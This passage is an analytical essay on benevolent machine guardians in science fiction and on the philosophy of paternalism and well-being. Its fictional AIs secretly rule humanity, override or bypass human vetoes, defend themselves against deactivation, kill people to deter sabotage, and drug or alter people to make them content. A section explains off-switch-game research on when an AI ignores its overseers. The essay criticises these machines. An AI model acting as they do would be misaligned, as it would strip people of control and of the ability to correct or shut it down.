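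Byerley is horrified, but Calvin is delighted. When he objects that mankind has lost its say in its own future, she answers that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces it did not understand. Now the Machines understand them. She says nobody knows what humanity's ultimate good would involve. It might be a pastoral life with fewer people, or one enormous city, and only the Machines have enough information to find out. Her approval fits what she says in the book's previous story, that she likes robots considerably better than human beings and that a robot would make the best possible official because the Laws would leave it incapable of tyranny.

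Calvin's comparison of the Machines with the climate is weak, because a drought does not single people out for their opinions. The Machines push people out of their jobs for theirs, hide what they are doing, and leave the victims nobody to appeal to. That is a tyranny, if a mild one. Her better argument is that the Machines keep the peace. Asimov was writing less than five years after Hiroshima, and Byerley's own remedy, a loyalty oath for executives, would also have restricted people's liberties. Stoddard, who thinks the story is almost a dramatised essay, reads it as a case for central planning in which the members of the Society for Humanity are parasites whom the Machines humanely neutralise.

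The Machines keep their rule secret because, Calvin says, people would be unhappy to learn of it and it might hurt their pride, and the Machines must not make people unhappy. They therefore count the distress of finding out that one has lost control as a harm, but not the loss itself.

### Harm to humanity

Calvin's reworded First Law became a separate law in Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). Two robots, Daneel and Giskard, come to believe that the First Law is incomplete because it protects only individuals. Daneel proposes a Zeroth Law, which ranks above the other three and puts "humanity" where the First Law has "a human being". Under the First Law a robot could never injure a person, but the Zeroth Law allows it if that prevents harm to humanity.

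The robots soon have to use it. Two men from a rival planet have a device that will make Earth's crust radioactive, quickly or slowly depending on the setting. Giskard, who can read and alter minds, could stop them. He lets them use the slow setting, which will make Earth uninhabitable over about a century and a half, because he thinks people have clung to their home planet too long and will settle the galaxy only if they have to leave. He doesn't ask any of the billions who live there. He is also unsure that he is right, and the strain of having done certain harm for an uncertain benefit destroys his brain.

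Giskard could not work out whether he had harmed humanity, because the Zeroth Law doesn't define the word. He has done a terrible injury to the people alive on Earth, but he may be the greatest benefactor of the species over the next twenty thousand years. Campbell's Machine also put the species first when it left people to freeze for the sake of the race. A robot can't examine humanity as a doctor can examine a patient before an operation, so it has to rely on forecasts. The law doesn't set how far ahead to look, and each extra century makes the forecast less reliable and increases the number of people affected.

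In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set many thousands of years later, Daneel admits that the Law proved almost unusable. He explains that one can estimate an injury to a person, who is a concrete object, but humanity is an abstraction. His solution is to help create a single galactic mind that would include every human. Humanity would then be one organism, and a robot could tell whether it was hurt. This solution is drastic because it changes people to suit the rule. Giskard's doubt, which Asimov presents as fatal to a robot, looks healthier. The Machines of 1950 showed no doubt, though they worked with the same abstraction.

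### Watchbirds and the meaning of murder

Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird", which *Galaxy* magazine published in February 1953, starts with a narrower duty. The American government orders thousands of flying machines to stop murders before they happen. A watchbird can detect a would-be murderer's unusual brain waves and glandular secretions from the air, then swoop down and stun him. Some killers give no such signs, so machines that relied on these signs would stop only an estimated seventy per cent of murders. To catch the rest, the designers add learning circuits, which let each bird work out new ways to recognise murder and share them at once with all the others. Gelsen, one of the manufacturers, is uneasy about letting machines make such decisions, but he cannot say why and gives in.

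The designers define murder as an act of violence by which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another. At first the watchbirds work very well. One knocks down a panicking thief who is about to shoot a grocer. A professional killer feels nothing when he works and so gives off none of the usual signs, but another watchbird detects him anyway and kills him when he keeps trying to aim. Violent crime falls by half, then by half again.

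Then a watchbird stuns a man in a slaughterhouse, because animals are living organisms and nobody has told the birds that killing them is different from killing people. The birds also stop an execution, a farmer whipping his horse, a hunter, and a fisherman whose family is starving. When an old man tries to swat a fly with a newspaper, a watchbird gives him a mild shock that stops his heart. Another drives a surgeon away after his first incision and stands guard while the patient dies. Eventually the birds protect even potatoes, and they stop farmers from ploughing because they have decided that the Earth is alive.

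The watchbirds have no central control, and a factory can deactivate them only when they come in for weekly repairs. After one factory deactivates some of them, the others conclude that watchbirds are living organisms too and that switching one off is murder. Macintyre, the chief engineer, had assured Gelsen that they had no more will of their own than a thermometer. He was right, but they defend themselves without one. Their self-defence follows from their definition of murder, much as the Machines' follows from Calvin's version of the First Law.

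Each extension is a reasonable step from the one before, but the total harm rises as crops rot and cattle starve in their pens. The watchbirds ignore starvation because, in Sheckley's words, it is "an act of omission". Asimov's robots, by contrast, must also prevent harm caused by inaction. Counting starvation as murder would not have solved the problem, because a watchbird would then have had to stop the farmer both from killing his wheat and from letting his family go hungry, with no way to weigh one against the other.

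The watchbirds fail even by their own measure. Because their definition of murder keeps widening, the number of murders they count rises steeply. They infer that stunning people has failed and start giving lethal shocks. Murders among humans also rise, to a record high, because the birds are too busy guarding cars and attacking spiders to stop them.

The catastrophe comes from trying to prevent the last thirty per cent of murders by giving the watchbirds learning circuits. Without those circuits, the birds would have prevented the rest, because they could arrive in time and the brain waves of real murderers would have kept them to roughly the right cases. Gelsen therefore overstates the problem when he says that the makers would have needed to know exactly what murder is to define it properly, and that if they had known, they would not have needed watchbirds. A policeman knows well enough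 what murder is, but he has difficulty getting there in time. The government repeats the mistake by sending up armoured Hawks, with even better learning circuits, to destroy the watchbirds. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers that there are other kinds of living organism to kill.

### Colossus and VIKI

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States hands its nuclear weapons to a sealed computer so that no frightened human can start a war. Colossus finds that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, called Guardian, and the two insist on a permanent link. When the governments cut it, the machines launch missiles until they get it back. In the film, the combined machine then broadcasts to the world. It has prevented war, as its makers wanted, and it will go on to deal with famine and disease. People will object that they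 have lost their freedom, but it tells them that freedom is an illusion and that they are losing only a feeling of pride. Few fictional machines put the fifth premise so plainly. To discourage sabotage, it also explodes two warheads in their silos and kills thousands of people, and it calmly regards this as a saving compared with a war. (The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has since proposed a much gentler guardian, an "AI Nanny", in earnest.)

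The film *I, Robot* (2004) takes its title and the Three Laws from Asimov but very little of his plots. VIKI, the central computer of a robot manufacturer, observes that people fight wars and poison the Earth, and concludes that the Laws require it to save them from themselves. The household robots under its control confine people to their homes and attack those who resist, whereas Asimov's Machines needed only to ruin an iodine plant. VIKI's speech repeats the familiar argument, with most of the emphasis on human folly. The film has a better scene about prediction, in which Spooner, a detective who hates robots, explains that one of them once pulled him from a sinking car and left a twelve-year-old girl to drown in another. It had calculated that he had a 45 per cent chance of survival and that she had 11 per cent. He doesn't dispute the figures, but says that 11 per cent was more than enough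 because she was somebody's baby.

### Who knows best

The third premise conflates knowing what will happen with knowing how much it matters to the person concerned, and Spooner's complaint separates the two. A machine might predict pricked fingers far better than Aurora Underhill and still know less than she does about what an evening's sewing is worth to her.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill relied on this second kind of knowledge in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. So Mill would not have objected to the watchbird that saved the grocer. Part of his reasoning was that "the most ordinary man or woman" knows his or her own feelings and circumstances immeasurably better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to work from general presumptions, which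 may be wrong or may not fit the case. He thought the strongest argument against the public interfering in purely personal conduct was that it would probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place.

In "The Evitable Conflict", Mackenzie gives a good example of such knowledge without seeing what it implies. The cotton industry still employs human buyers, who grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, teasing it apart and touching it with their tongues. The Machines cannot replace them because nobody, including the buyers, can say exactly what they are testing for. If this is true of cotton, it is probably true of what makes a marriage or a job worth having. Calvin has just read Mackenzie's interview, yet she still trusts the Machines to discover the ultimate good of humanity.

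But Mill's argument is about odds, which can change. He was thinking of Victorian magistrates and busybodies, who knew little about the people they wanted to improve. The brain on Wing IV watches Underhill all day and notices when he shudders. A machine that had followed someone closely for thirty years might well know that he will regret the motorcycle.

People are also worse at looking after their own interests than Mill supposed. The American philosopher Sarah Conly builds her defence of paternalism on this in *Against Autonomy* (2013), drawing on decades of psychological research into how people misjudge risks and give too much weight to the present. A smoker who wants to see her grandchildren grow up is failing by her own standards, and Conly thinks the state should ban cigarettes, not just print warnings on the packet. But she supports a ban only if the banned activity conflicts with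 people's own long-term goals and the ban works, does more good than harm, and is the most efficient way to get the result.

The humanoids would fail Conly's test badly. They ban novels and needles, and neither conflicts with Aurora's long-term goals. Conly wants to help people reach the ends they already have, while the humanoids replace those ends with safety. A machine that took her conditions seriously would be a harder case. Her paternalism is limited in practice partly by clumsy governments, blunt laws and the cost of policing. A very capable machine would have none of these problems and could apply the test to every choice a person makes. Each restriction might pass on its own, a ban on motorcycles this year and on a second glass of wine the next, but after a few hundred of them the person would have little left to decide. Conly could fairly reply that the harm of each new restriction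 should include how much choice the earlier ones have already taken away. But the machine would then have to count the loss of choice as a harm, which contradicts the fifth premise.

### Whether losing a choice is a harm

Mill had a second argument, which doesn't depend on who knows best. He granted that others might guide someone down a good path and keep him out of harm's way, but asked what would then be his "comparative worth as a human being". He thought that people develop judgment and character only by making choices, as muscles develop only with use. He imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn and try cases in court, and said that replacing living men and women with them would be a considerable loss. Anyone who agrees with him will reject the fifth premise, whatever the machine can predict.

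A defender of the guardian could object that a loss nobody feels is no loss, and that people hand over choices to doctors and accountants with relief. John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) describes a man who wakes in a room with someone he very much wants to talk to. He stays gladly, not knowing that the door is locked. Locke argued that the man stays willingly but is not free. The guardian's defender can ask what the man has lost because of the lock, and if the conversation lasts until someone quietly unlocks the door, it is hard to name anything.

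The lock harms the man inside if he wants to leave or if the building catches fire. The guardian who locked the door would have to be certain that neither would happen. So even someone who thinks choice has no value in itself has a reason to leave the door unlocked, because the guardian might be wrong about what the man wants or needs. This reason is weaker than Mill's, but a machine that cares only about results can accept it.

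### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) expresses this reason mathematically, as a game between a human and a robot whose only goal is what is good for her. The robot is considering an action worth U to her, where U may be positive or negative. She knows U, but the robot does not. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or tell her what it intends and wait for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

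Suppose, with invented numbers, that a humanoid is considering taking away Aurora's needles. It believes there is a 70 per cent chance that this would be good for her, worth 10, and a 30 per cent chance that it would be bad, worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Switching itself off is worth 0, so a machine that compared only those two options would take the needles. If it waits and she always chooses correctly, she lets it proceed in the good case and stops it in the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The machine therefore gains 6 by leaving the decision to her, even if it doesn't value her freedom, because her veto gives it information about what is good for her.

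Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general. If the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain about U, and human error then starts to matter. In the table, Aurora makes the wrong decision equally often in the good and bad cases, which is a simpler pattern of error than the one in their paper.

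| Machine's confidence that removal is good for her | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine that is 70 per cent confident it is right will let a person stop it even if she makes many mistakes, but a machine that is certain will bypass her if there is any chance that she will wrongly stop it. Guardian machines in fiction are nearly always certain. Builders cannot solve this by making a machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies becomes less useful, because it cannot tell which actions are worth proposing.

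### What the result depends on

The human's decision has to be good evidence of what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on her own, and they agree that it would be irresponsible to show her a big red off switch. VIKI tells people that they are like children, and nothing in the mathematics would stop a machine that believed this. Nor could the machine find out whether it was right just by watching people. If Aurora keeps sewing and keeps pricking her fingers, she may love sewing or she may be bad at judging risks. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, no one can work out both a person's goals and her rationality from her behaviour without first making assumptions about what she ought to want.

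The machine must also consider the right possibilities about what people want. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied robots that try to infer from orders how much a person cares about various features of the world. They proved that such a robot will never follow an order if no combination of weights on those features would make the order the best choice. A humanoid whose model says that people care about safety and comfort, in unknown proportions, will be uncertain, as the theory recommends. But no proportion of the two makes "give me back my hammer" the best order when a humanoid can mend the door, so it will treat the order as a human error. In the paper's simulations, robots whose models lacked features that people cared about obeyed less than they should have, while robots with superfluous features obeyed more. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility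 in the CIRL Framework*, also constructed cases where a programmer's mistake in the range of possible goals removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. Sledge made this sort of mistake, and a humanoid's uncertainty about how to weigh safety against comfort would not have corrected it.

The third premise, and the guardian's favourite, is that it knows more than people do. In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that a robot may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. Old code on the new system fails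 harmlessly, but new code on the old system crashes the computer. If the assistant always asks, the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, so the best assistant sometimes doesn't ask. An assistant that shares the user's goals and knows everything she knows never needs to ask, so the third premise, in its strongest form, makes the off switch pointless for such a machine. The switch stays useful because people know things about their own lives that the machine doesn't, like the cotton buyers' feel for cotton.

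The machine must also have no better way of finding out what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch and consult those sources before deciding. It must also value learning what people want. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an artificial agent might not value learning, and that even one that did could not be certain of learning what people actually prefer. Finally, asking must impose no burden. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results fail without this assumption, which matters for a machine that would have to consult billions of people about things like their needles.

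Finally, the game lasts one round, while a guardian would be around for generations. Over many rounds, the robots that Milli and colleagues simulated learned what the human wanted and obeyed less and less, until they followed only the orders that were already correct. Milli and colleagues count this as an advantage when the robot's model is accurate, since people do better when the robot corrects their mistakes than when it carries them out. But people may also get worse at making decisions because the machine makes them, as happened to the people in Forster's story. A machine that began in the first row of the table could move down it year by year as its confidence in its model grew, while the people it served made more of the mistakes that would justify ignoring them.

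## Engineered contentment and what is wrong with it

Engineered contentment means making people satisfied by changing their minds or their experience rather than their situation. A machine can do this when people are unhappy with its care, instead of changing the care. Williamson's humanoids do it when they operate on Sledge and give Ruth Forester euphoride. Most readers find this more repellent than a ban on needles, though it is harder to say what is wrong with it. Aurora Underhill misses her needles, while Sledge misses nothing after his operation and is much more cheerful than he was during nearly fifty years on the run.

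### What a machine might count

If the builders of a machine tell it to make people's lives go well, they also have to tell it what to measure. They might choose pleasure or the satisfaction of people's desires, or settle for an absence of complaint, which is the easiest to count. Or they might list things they believe are good for a person whether or not he enjoys them, such as knowledge, friendship, health and doing things for himself.

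A machine that measures pleasure can please Underhill by giving back his car or by giving him a drug. The drug takes fewer resources and avoids the risk that he will hit a cyclist.

A machine that aimed to satisfy Underhill's desires would give him the car he wants and not the drug, but it could also change what he wants. Suppose he wants ten things and has six of them. If the machine measures the proportion of his desires that it has satisfied, it can raise his score from 60 to 100 per cent by supplying the other four things or by removing his wish for them. Counting satisfied desires would prevent this, because removing the four wishes would leave the count at six. But the machine could then raise the count by giving him new wishes that are easy to satisfy. The English philosopher Derek Parfit described such a case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone injects a man with an addictive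 drug that gives no pleasure and does no harm. The man wakes every morning with an intense desire for another dose, and he has a lifetime's supply. He satisfies a strong desire every day, but hardly anyone would think his life had improved.

Complaints are easier still to reduce, because people stop complaining when they are frightened. At the end of "With Folded Hands", Underhill claims to be perfectly happy so that the machines won't operate on him. A machine that counted complaints would record this as a success, although he is wretched.

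The list is harder to cheat, because if it includes Underhill doing things for himself, no operation that leaves him sitting with folded hands will score well, however cheerful he is afterwards. The machine could still change him, but it would have to turn him into someone who does more, which is roughly what a good teacher tries to do. But somebody has to write the list, and they could leave out something important. If it included friendship but not enjoyment, the machine might make him go to a party every evening, whether or not he enjoyed it.

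One way to fix the measure of desires is to count only the desires people had before the machine arrived. That gives the right answer about Sledge, who had spent decades trying to destroy the humanoids. It works less well for anyone who was ten at the time. It doesn't work at all for people born later, who have no earlier desires to count and are the subject of much of the fiction about engineered contentment.

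### The Joy Makers

In 1955, James Gunn published *Star Bridge*, a novel he wrote with Williamson, and three magazine stories about a science of happiness. He later combined the stories into *The Joy Makers* (1961), which covers about a century and a half. What its caretakers try to maximize changes over that time.

In the first part, businessman Joshua Hunt visits a new company, Hedonics, Inc., and sits in a chair that diagnoses his ailments and cures them on the spot. The chair costs very little. For complete happiness, the customer must give the company everything he owns, and it will house him, feed him and manage his life. This is nearly the same contract that the humanoid put on Underhill's desk. Hunt loses half his savings when his wife signs, and he tries to ruin the company but fails. According to Kirkus Reviews, he then finds that he cannot change his mind and enter the paradise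 he turned down.

By 2035 the pursuit of happiness is compulsory under an amendment to the American Constitution. The main character of the second part is a Hedonist, a sort of doctor, teacher and priest with hundreds of people in his care. According to Fantasy Literature's *The Joy Makers by James Gunn*, he trains them to substitute, devalue, project and suppress. They learn, for example, to think less of what they cannot have. This already raises satisfaction by changing the person, but the pupils must do the work themselves, and philosophers have recommended something like it since antiquity. Gunn quotes the Stoic Epictetus at the head of one chapter. People who don't respond face harsher measures. Science Fiction Ruminations (2012) mentions compulsory plastic surgery for the unhappy and lobotomies for incurable cases whose misery might spread.

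The Hedonist's superiors then decide to replace him with drugs and "realies", an artificial reality. The radicals among them hold that the only good is "the sentient pleasure of the moment". Kirkus Reviews describes the change as putting "pleasure" in place of "happiness". The change also removes the last thing people had to do for themselves. Someone in a realie need not know anything about his situation, unlike someone who has learned to devalue a lost job but still knows he has lost it.

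The third part takes place in about 2150. D'glas, a colonist from Venus, comes to Earth because mechanical duplicates of humans have been infiltrating his planet. He finds the streets empty. Everyone except one young woman in hiding is floating in fluid in a sealed cell, and the Council's building, which has become an enormous computer, looks after them. Judged by pleasure alone, the computer has done nearly as well as anything could. It is presumably interested in Venus because the people there are still sometimes unhappy.

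D'glas tells the woman that it would have been "constant hell to have heaven always available for the asking." This is a rather weak objection to the computer, though plenty of readers will agree with it. He is predicting that people would tire of the bliss. If they did, a competent computer would add some difficulty and disappointment to increase their pleasure. A better objection is that the people in the cells do nothing, know nothing and have nobody, but that requires judging their lives by a standard other than how they feel.

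The computer also tries to satisfy D'glas by giving him one invented adventure after another. According to Fantasy Literature, the ending casts doubt on what is real. Science Fiction Ruminations calls it too sweet and suggests that Gunn made it so on purpose. D'glas may have beaten the computer, or he may still be inside it. In the second case, the computer has worked out that he wants to defeat it and has given him the experience of doing so. He feels triumphant and wrongly believes that he has what he wanted. A measure of satisfied desires based only on whether people believe their wishes have come true would not distinguish this from a real victory.

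### The people behind UniComp

In Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970), a computer called UniComp decides where everyone on Earth lives, what work they do, whom they may marry and whether they may have children. Each person receives a monthly drug treatment that keeps them placid and helpful. People are kind to each other and worry about anyone who seems unwell, but they see the wish to choose one's own job as a sign of illness.

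The hero, Chip, has an eccentric grandfather who advises him to try wanting something, preferably a day or two before his next treatment, when the drugs are weakest. UniComp thus uses drugs to remove wishes that would be inconvenient to grant, and it has to repeat the treatment every month because the wishes come back. Chip later meets people who have tricked their doctors into lowering the dose and who feel more of everything, including misery.

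After years as a fugitive, Chip leads a small party underground to blow up UniComp and finds that people are running the computer. These programmers take no treatments and live in luxury. Their leader is Wei, a founder of the system whom everyone believes is long dead. They recruit any rebel who reaches them, so Chip pretends to join, and later kills Wei and destroys the computer.

The discovery makes the novel hard to classify. UniComp is a tool, so the condition of sincerity applies to Wei. He claims to be looking after mankind, but he has exempted himself and his friends from the treatment he thinks good for everyone else, and he shows no sign of being willing to give up his position if people could manage without him. That makes the book partly a story about tyranny. If Chip had found no one underground, it would have been much closer to Williamson's work.

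But the drugged citizens' lives would be the same whatever Wei's motives, so if something is wrong with their contentment, it would be wrong even if he were a saint, and it was wrong before Chip found out who was responsible. Because Levin gives readers a villain to be angry with, they may finish the book without deciding whether a sincere machine would have been entitled to give the same injections. Wei's motives still matter, because a ruler who enjoys ruling may later use the drugs for something worse.

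### Comfort on the Axiom

Nobody drugs or operates on the passengers in the Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008). A corporation has buried the Earth in rubbish and sent people on a five-year cruise aboard luxury starships while robots clean up. Seven hundred years later, their descendants are still aboard. On one ship, the Axiom, they lie in floating chairs, drink their meals from cups and talk to each other through screens a few inches from their faces. They have grown so fat and weak that a passenger who falls out of his chair waits for a robot to put him back.

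The autopilot, Auto, follows a secret order from the head of the corporation, who had concluded that the clean-up had failed and the ships should never return. The order may have been sensible when he gave it. When a robot brings back a living plant, which shows that Earth can support life again, Auto tries to get rid of the plant. When Auto tells the captain that he will survive on the Axiom, the captain answers, "I don't want to survive. I want to live."

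This is the enfeeblement that Forster described, plus an order that no one has looked at for centuries. Comfort has changed what the passengers want, though no one planned it. Judged by how little they complain, they are doing very well, and their desires are probably satisfied too, since the ship supplies everything they can think of. But their wants turn out to be shallow, and learning that something else exists is enough to change them, without any argument. When one woman's screen fails, she notices for the first time that the ship has a swimming pool. The captain asks the computer to define "Earth", stays up half the night asking about farms and dancing, and decides that he wants to go home.

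The film is optimistic about how quickly people would recover, but it still suggests that contentment based on ignorance is easier to undo than contentment based on surgery. Sledge, for example, would be unaffected by any amount of reading about rhodomagnetism.

### Nozick's experience machine

A reader who recoils from Gunn's sealed cells might be reacting to the fluid or to the thought of a computer in charge. The American philosopher Robert Nozick tried to remove such distractions in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes on his brain would think he was writing a great novel or making a friend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes a later version, in which friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, everyone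 else may have one too, and the user forgets having plugged in. Nozick asked whether anyone would choose to plug in for life.

He expected most people to refuse, and he took their refusal as evidence against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. The argument can be set out in four premises:

1. Life in the machine would contain more pleasure than life outside it.
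2. Most reasonable people, told to ignore their responsibilities to others, would still choose reality.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake, and not only for the pleasure it brings.
4. If something matters to most reasonable people for its own sake, it is probably good for people in itself.

If all four are true, pleasure is probably not the only thing that makes a life go well. The same argument would work against any theory that counts only what goes on in a person's mind. Nozick suggested that other things people want might also count. They want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with something deeper than a world human beings have made. He called someone in a tank "an indeterminate blob" who was neither brave nor kind nor witty.

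The fourth premise includes the word "probably" because it moves from what people value to what is valuable. Most people also value money, but that doesn't make money valuable in itself. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, criticize the second and third premises on empirical grounds. They say that people stop preferring reality when confounding details are removed from the scenario, and that reality's intrinsic value is not the best explanation of people's answers.

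### Leaving the machine, and advising Boris

Felipe De Brigard tested the argument in 2010 by asking people whether they would leave an experience machine, rather than whether they would enter one. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to the door and explains that there has been a mistake. The householder's brain is in an experience machine, and his whole life so far has been a computer program. The man asks whether he would like to come out. De Brigard put the question to 72 American undergraduates in three groups of 24. He told one group nothing about their real lives, and 54 per cent wanted to leave. He told another group that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 13 per cent wanted to leave. He told the last group that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and only half wanted to leave.

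De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they already have, real or not. Psychologists use the term "status quo bias" for an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. If this bias explains people's answers to Nozick's question, the third premise is false.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the 13 per cent with the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine and attributes the difference to status quo bias, but it doesn't mention the prison. Someone without that bias might still reasonably prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The group told nothing about their real lives is a fairer comparison.

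Dan Weijers, a philosopher in New Zealand, supplied the other half of that comparison. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014), he gave first-year marketing and philosophy students questionnaires that each presented one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction.

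Weijers then designed a scenario meant to avoid these distortions. The students had to advise a stranger called Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. Of 82 students, 54.5 per cent said that the machine would be best for him. Weijers concluded only that the scenario gave no strong evidence for or against theories that count only mental states.

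Rowland (2017) pointed out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that Boris's two lives differ in how pleasant they are as well as in whether they are real. Someone who valued both pleasure and reality might still send him to the machine because it was so much more enjoyable. Rowland therefore rewrote the scenario so that Boris would be equally happy either way and gave it to 81 people recruited online. This time 73 (90 per cent) chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

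In later experiments, Weijers (2018) tested how other people affect the choice. *Experience Machine Experiments* reports that when he asked 140 Americans about a clean version of Nozick's machine, 42 per cent said they should accept a place in it. He gave another 101 a version in which all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would never be in touch with them again. In that group, 68 per cent said they should accept.

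| Experiment | People asked | Choice | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 | Leave the machine for an unknown life | 54% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 | Leave the machine for prison | 13% |
| De Brigard, 2010 | 24 | Leave the machine for riches in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers, 2014 | 79 | Enter Nozick's machine | 84% |
| Weijers, 2014 | 82 | Advise Boris, machine more enjoyable | about 45% |
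| Rowland, 2017 | 81 | Advise Boris, equally happy either way | 90% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 140 | Enter a machine | 58% |
| Weijers, 2018 | 101 | Enter a machine after family and friends have | 32% |

### How much status quo bias explains

When people start in reality, 84 per cent choose reality. When they start in the machine and know nothing about the life outside, 54 per cent do. If the two groups were alike and nobody would switch whichever side they started on, then roughly 54 per cent would choose reality from either side, 16 per cent would choose the machine from either side, and 30 per cent would keep whatever they had. The groups were not alike, since the students came from different countries and read different stories, and a result from 24 people could easily be 20 points out. Still, these figures hardly support the view that nobody cares about reality.

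Responses to the Boris scenario support the same conclusion. They differ from responses to Nozick's original by about 40 percentage points, and Weijers used intermediate versions to trace the difference. Removing irrelevant details accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and giving the stranger a life already divided between machine and reality for another 12. The last two changes should both weaken status quo bias, so the bias might explain as many as 24 of the 40 points. The rest seem to come from how the question was put.

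Nozick's second premise owes part of its appeal to status quo bias, because his readers consider the choice from outside the machine. But that bias doesn't explain Rowland's result, since his Boris has no status quo to preserve, or why half of De Brigard's students would leave the only life they had ever known for one they knew nothing about.

Preferring the status quo may not always be a bias. A father who refuses to exchange his children for slightly nicer ones is preferring the status quo, and nobody would want to correct him. Weijers wondered in 2018 whether most or all of the supposed bias might be attachment to particular people, and his own figures give that idea some support. If he is right, many people want reality less for metaphysical reasons than because they don't want to lose their families. Gunn's cells would separate them from their families, since each person floats alone.

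### What a hedonist can say

Hedonists have several replies to Nozick. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, describes how they have used the experiments to deny that a preference for reality is widespread. Rowland's 90 per cent is evidence against them, but they can answer with what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the freebie problem, which is that choosing reality sacrifices nothing if the two lives are equally pleasant. Even someone who was 95 per cent sure of hedonism would choose reality in case it mattered after all. So the result shows that people give reality some weight or are hedging, but not how much they would give up for it. Rowland also gave people no option to say that the lives were equally good, though only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference.

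Hedonists can also separate what is good for a person from what is good in general. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that people prefer the real life because it benefits the rest of the world, which is a moral reason rather than one about well-being. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that people want contact with reality because wanting it has usually led to pleasure, so even the wish to stay out of the machine comes from pleasure. That may be partly true, but a desire can continue after its original cause is gone, as when a man who took up the violin to please his mother keeps playing after she dies.

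De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds the example of Second Life, an online world whose users find meaning in simulated experience. The example can support either side of the argument, because the people they meet there are real.

The boldest reply is to accept the conclusion. The people in Gunn's cells feel wonderful and regret nothing, so on this view only the horrified visitor from Venus has a problem. A hedonist who says this can still condemn most of the humanoids' work, since Underhill is terrified and Aurora was bored. He can also doubt that any real machine would work as promised for long. But he has to say that Sledge benefited from the operation, and few people will agree. The philosopher Kelly Inglis asked people in 2021 about a future in which everyone was plugged into a machine that gave pure pleasure with no simulated world, and 5.3 per cent thought it would be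 a good one. Unpopularity doesn't refute a theory of well-being, though, and none of the respondents had experienced such a machine.

People might be more willing to take a drug than to enter an experience machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent of people would choose the machine, but 53 per cent would take an experience pill, which makes them feel better without changing what they see. Huxley's soma is closer to the pill than to the machine. People who take the pill remain among their families, but their feelings may no longer fit what is happening to them.

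### Preferences that adapt

The argument from adaptive preferences is an objection to using satisfied desires as a measure of well-being. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, without learning anything about them or noticing the change. Elster asked why satisfied wants should be the test of a just society if those wants have already shrunk to fit what the society allows. He thought that deliberately training oneself to want less was different, and compatible with freedom. By that standard, an adult who chooses to study with Gunn's Hedonist may be acting freely, but the small children in the Hedonist's morning class are not.

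The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to real lives in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes women in a poor desert region of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They knew no other way to live, so they were not angry about it until a government programme reached them. They then began to complain and make demands, so a machine that measured welfare by counting complaints would have rated the programme as harmful.

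Nussbaum's remedy is a list of what people should be able to do and be, such as living in good health, forming friendships and having some control over their surroundings. It leaves them free not to do these things, so someone with plenty of food may still fast. A machine that followed her list would have to make sure that Underhill could go to parties, but it could not force him to go.

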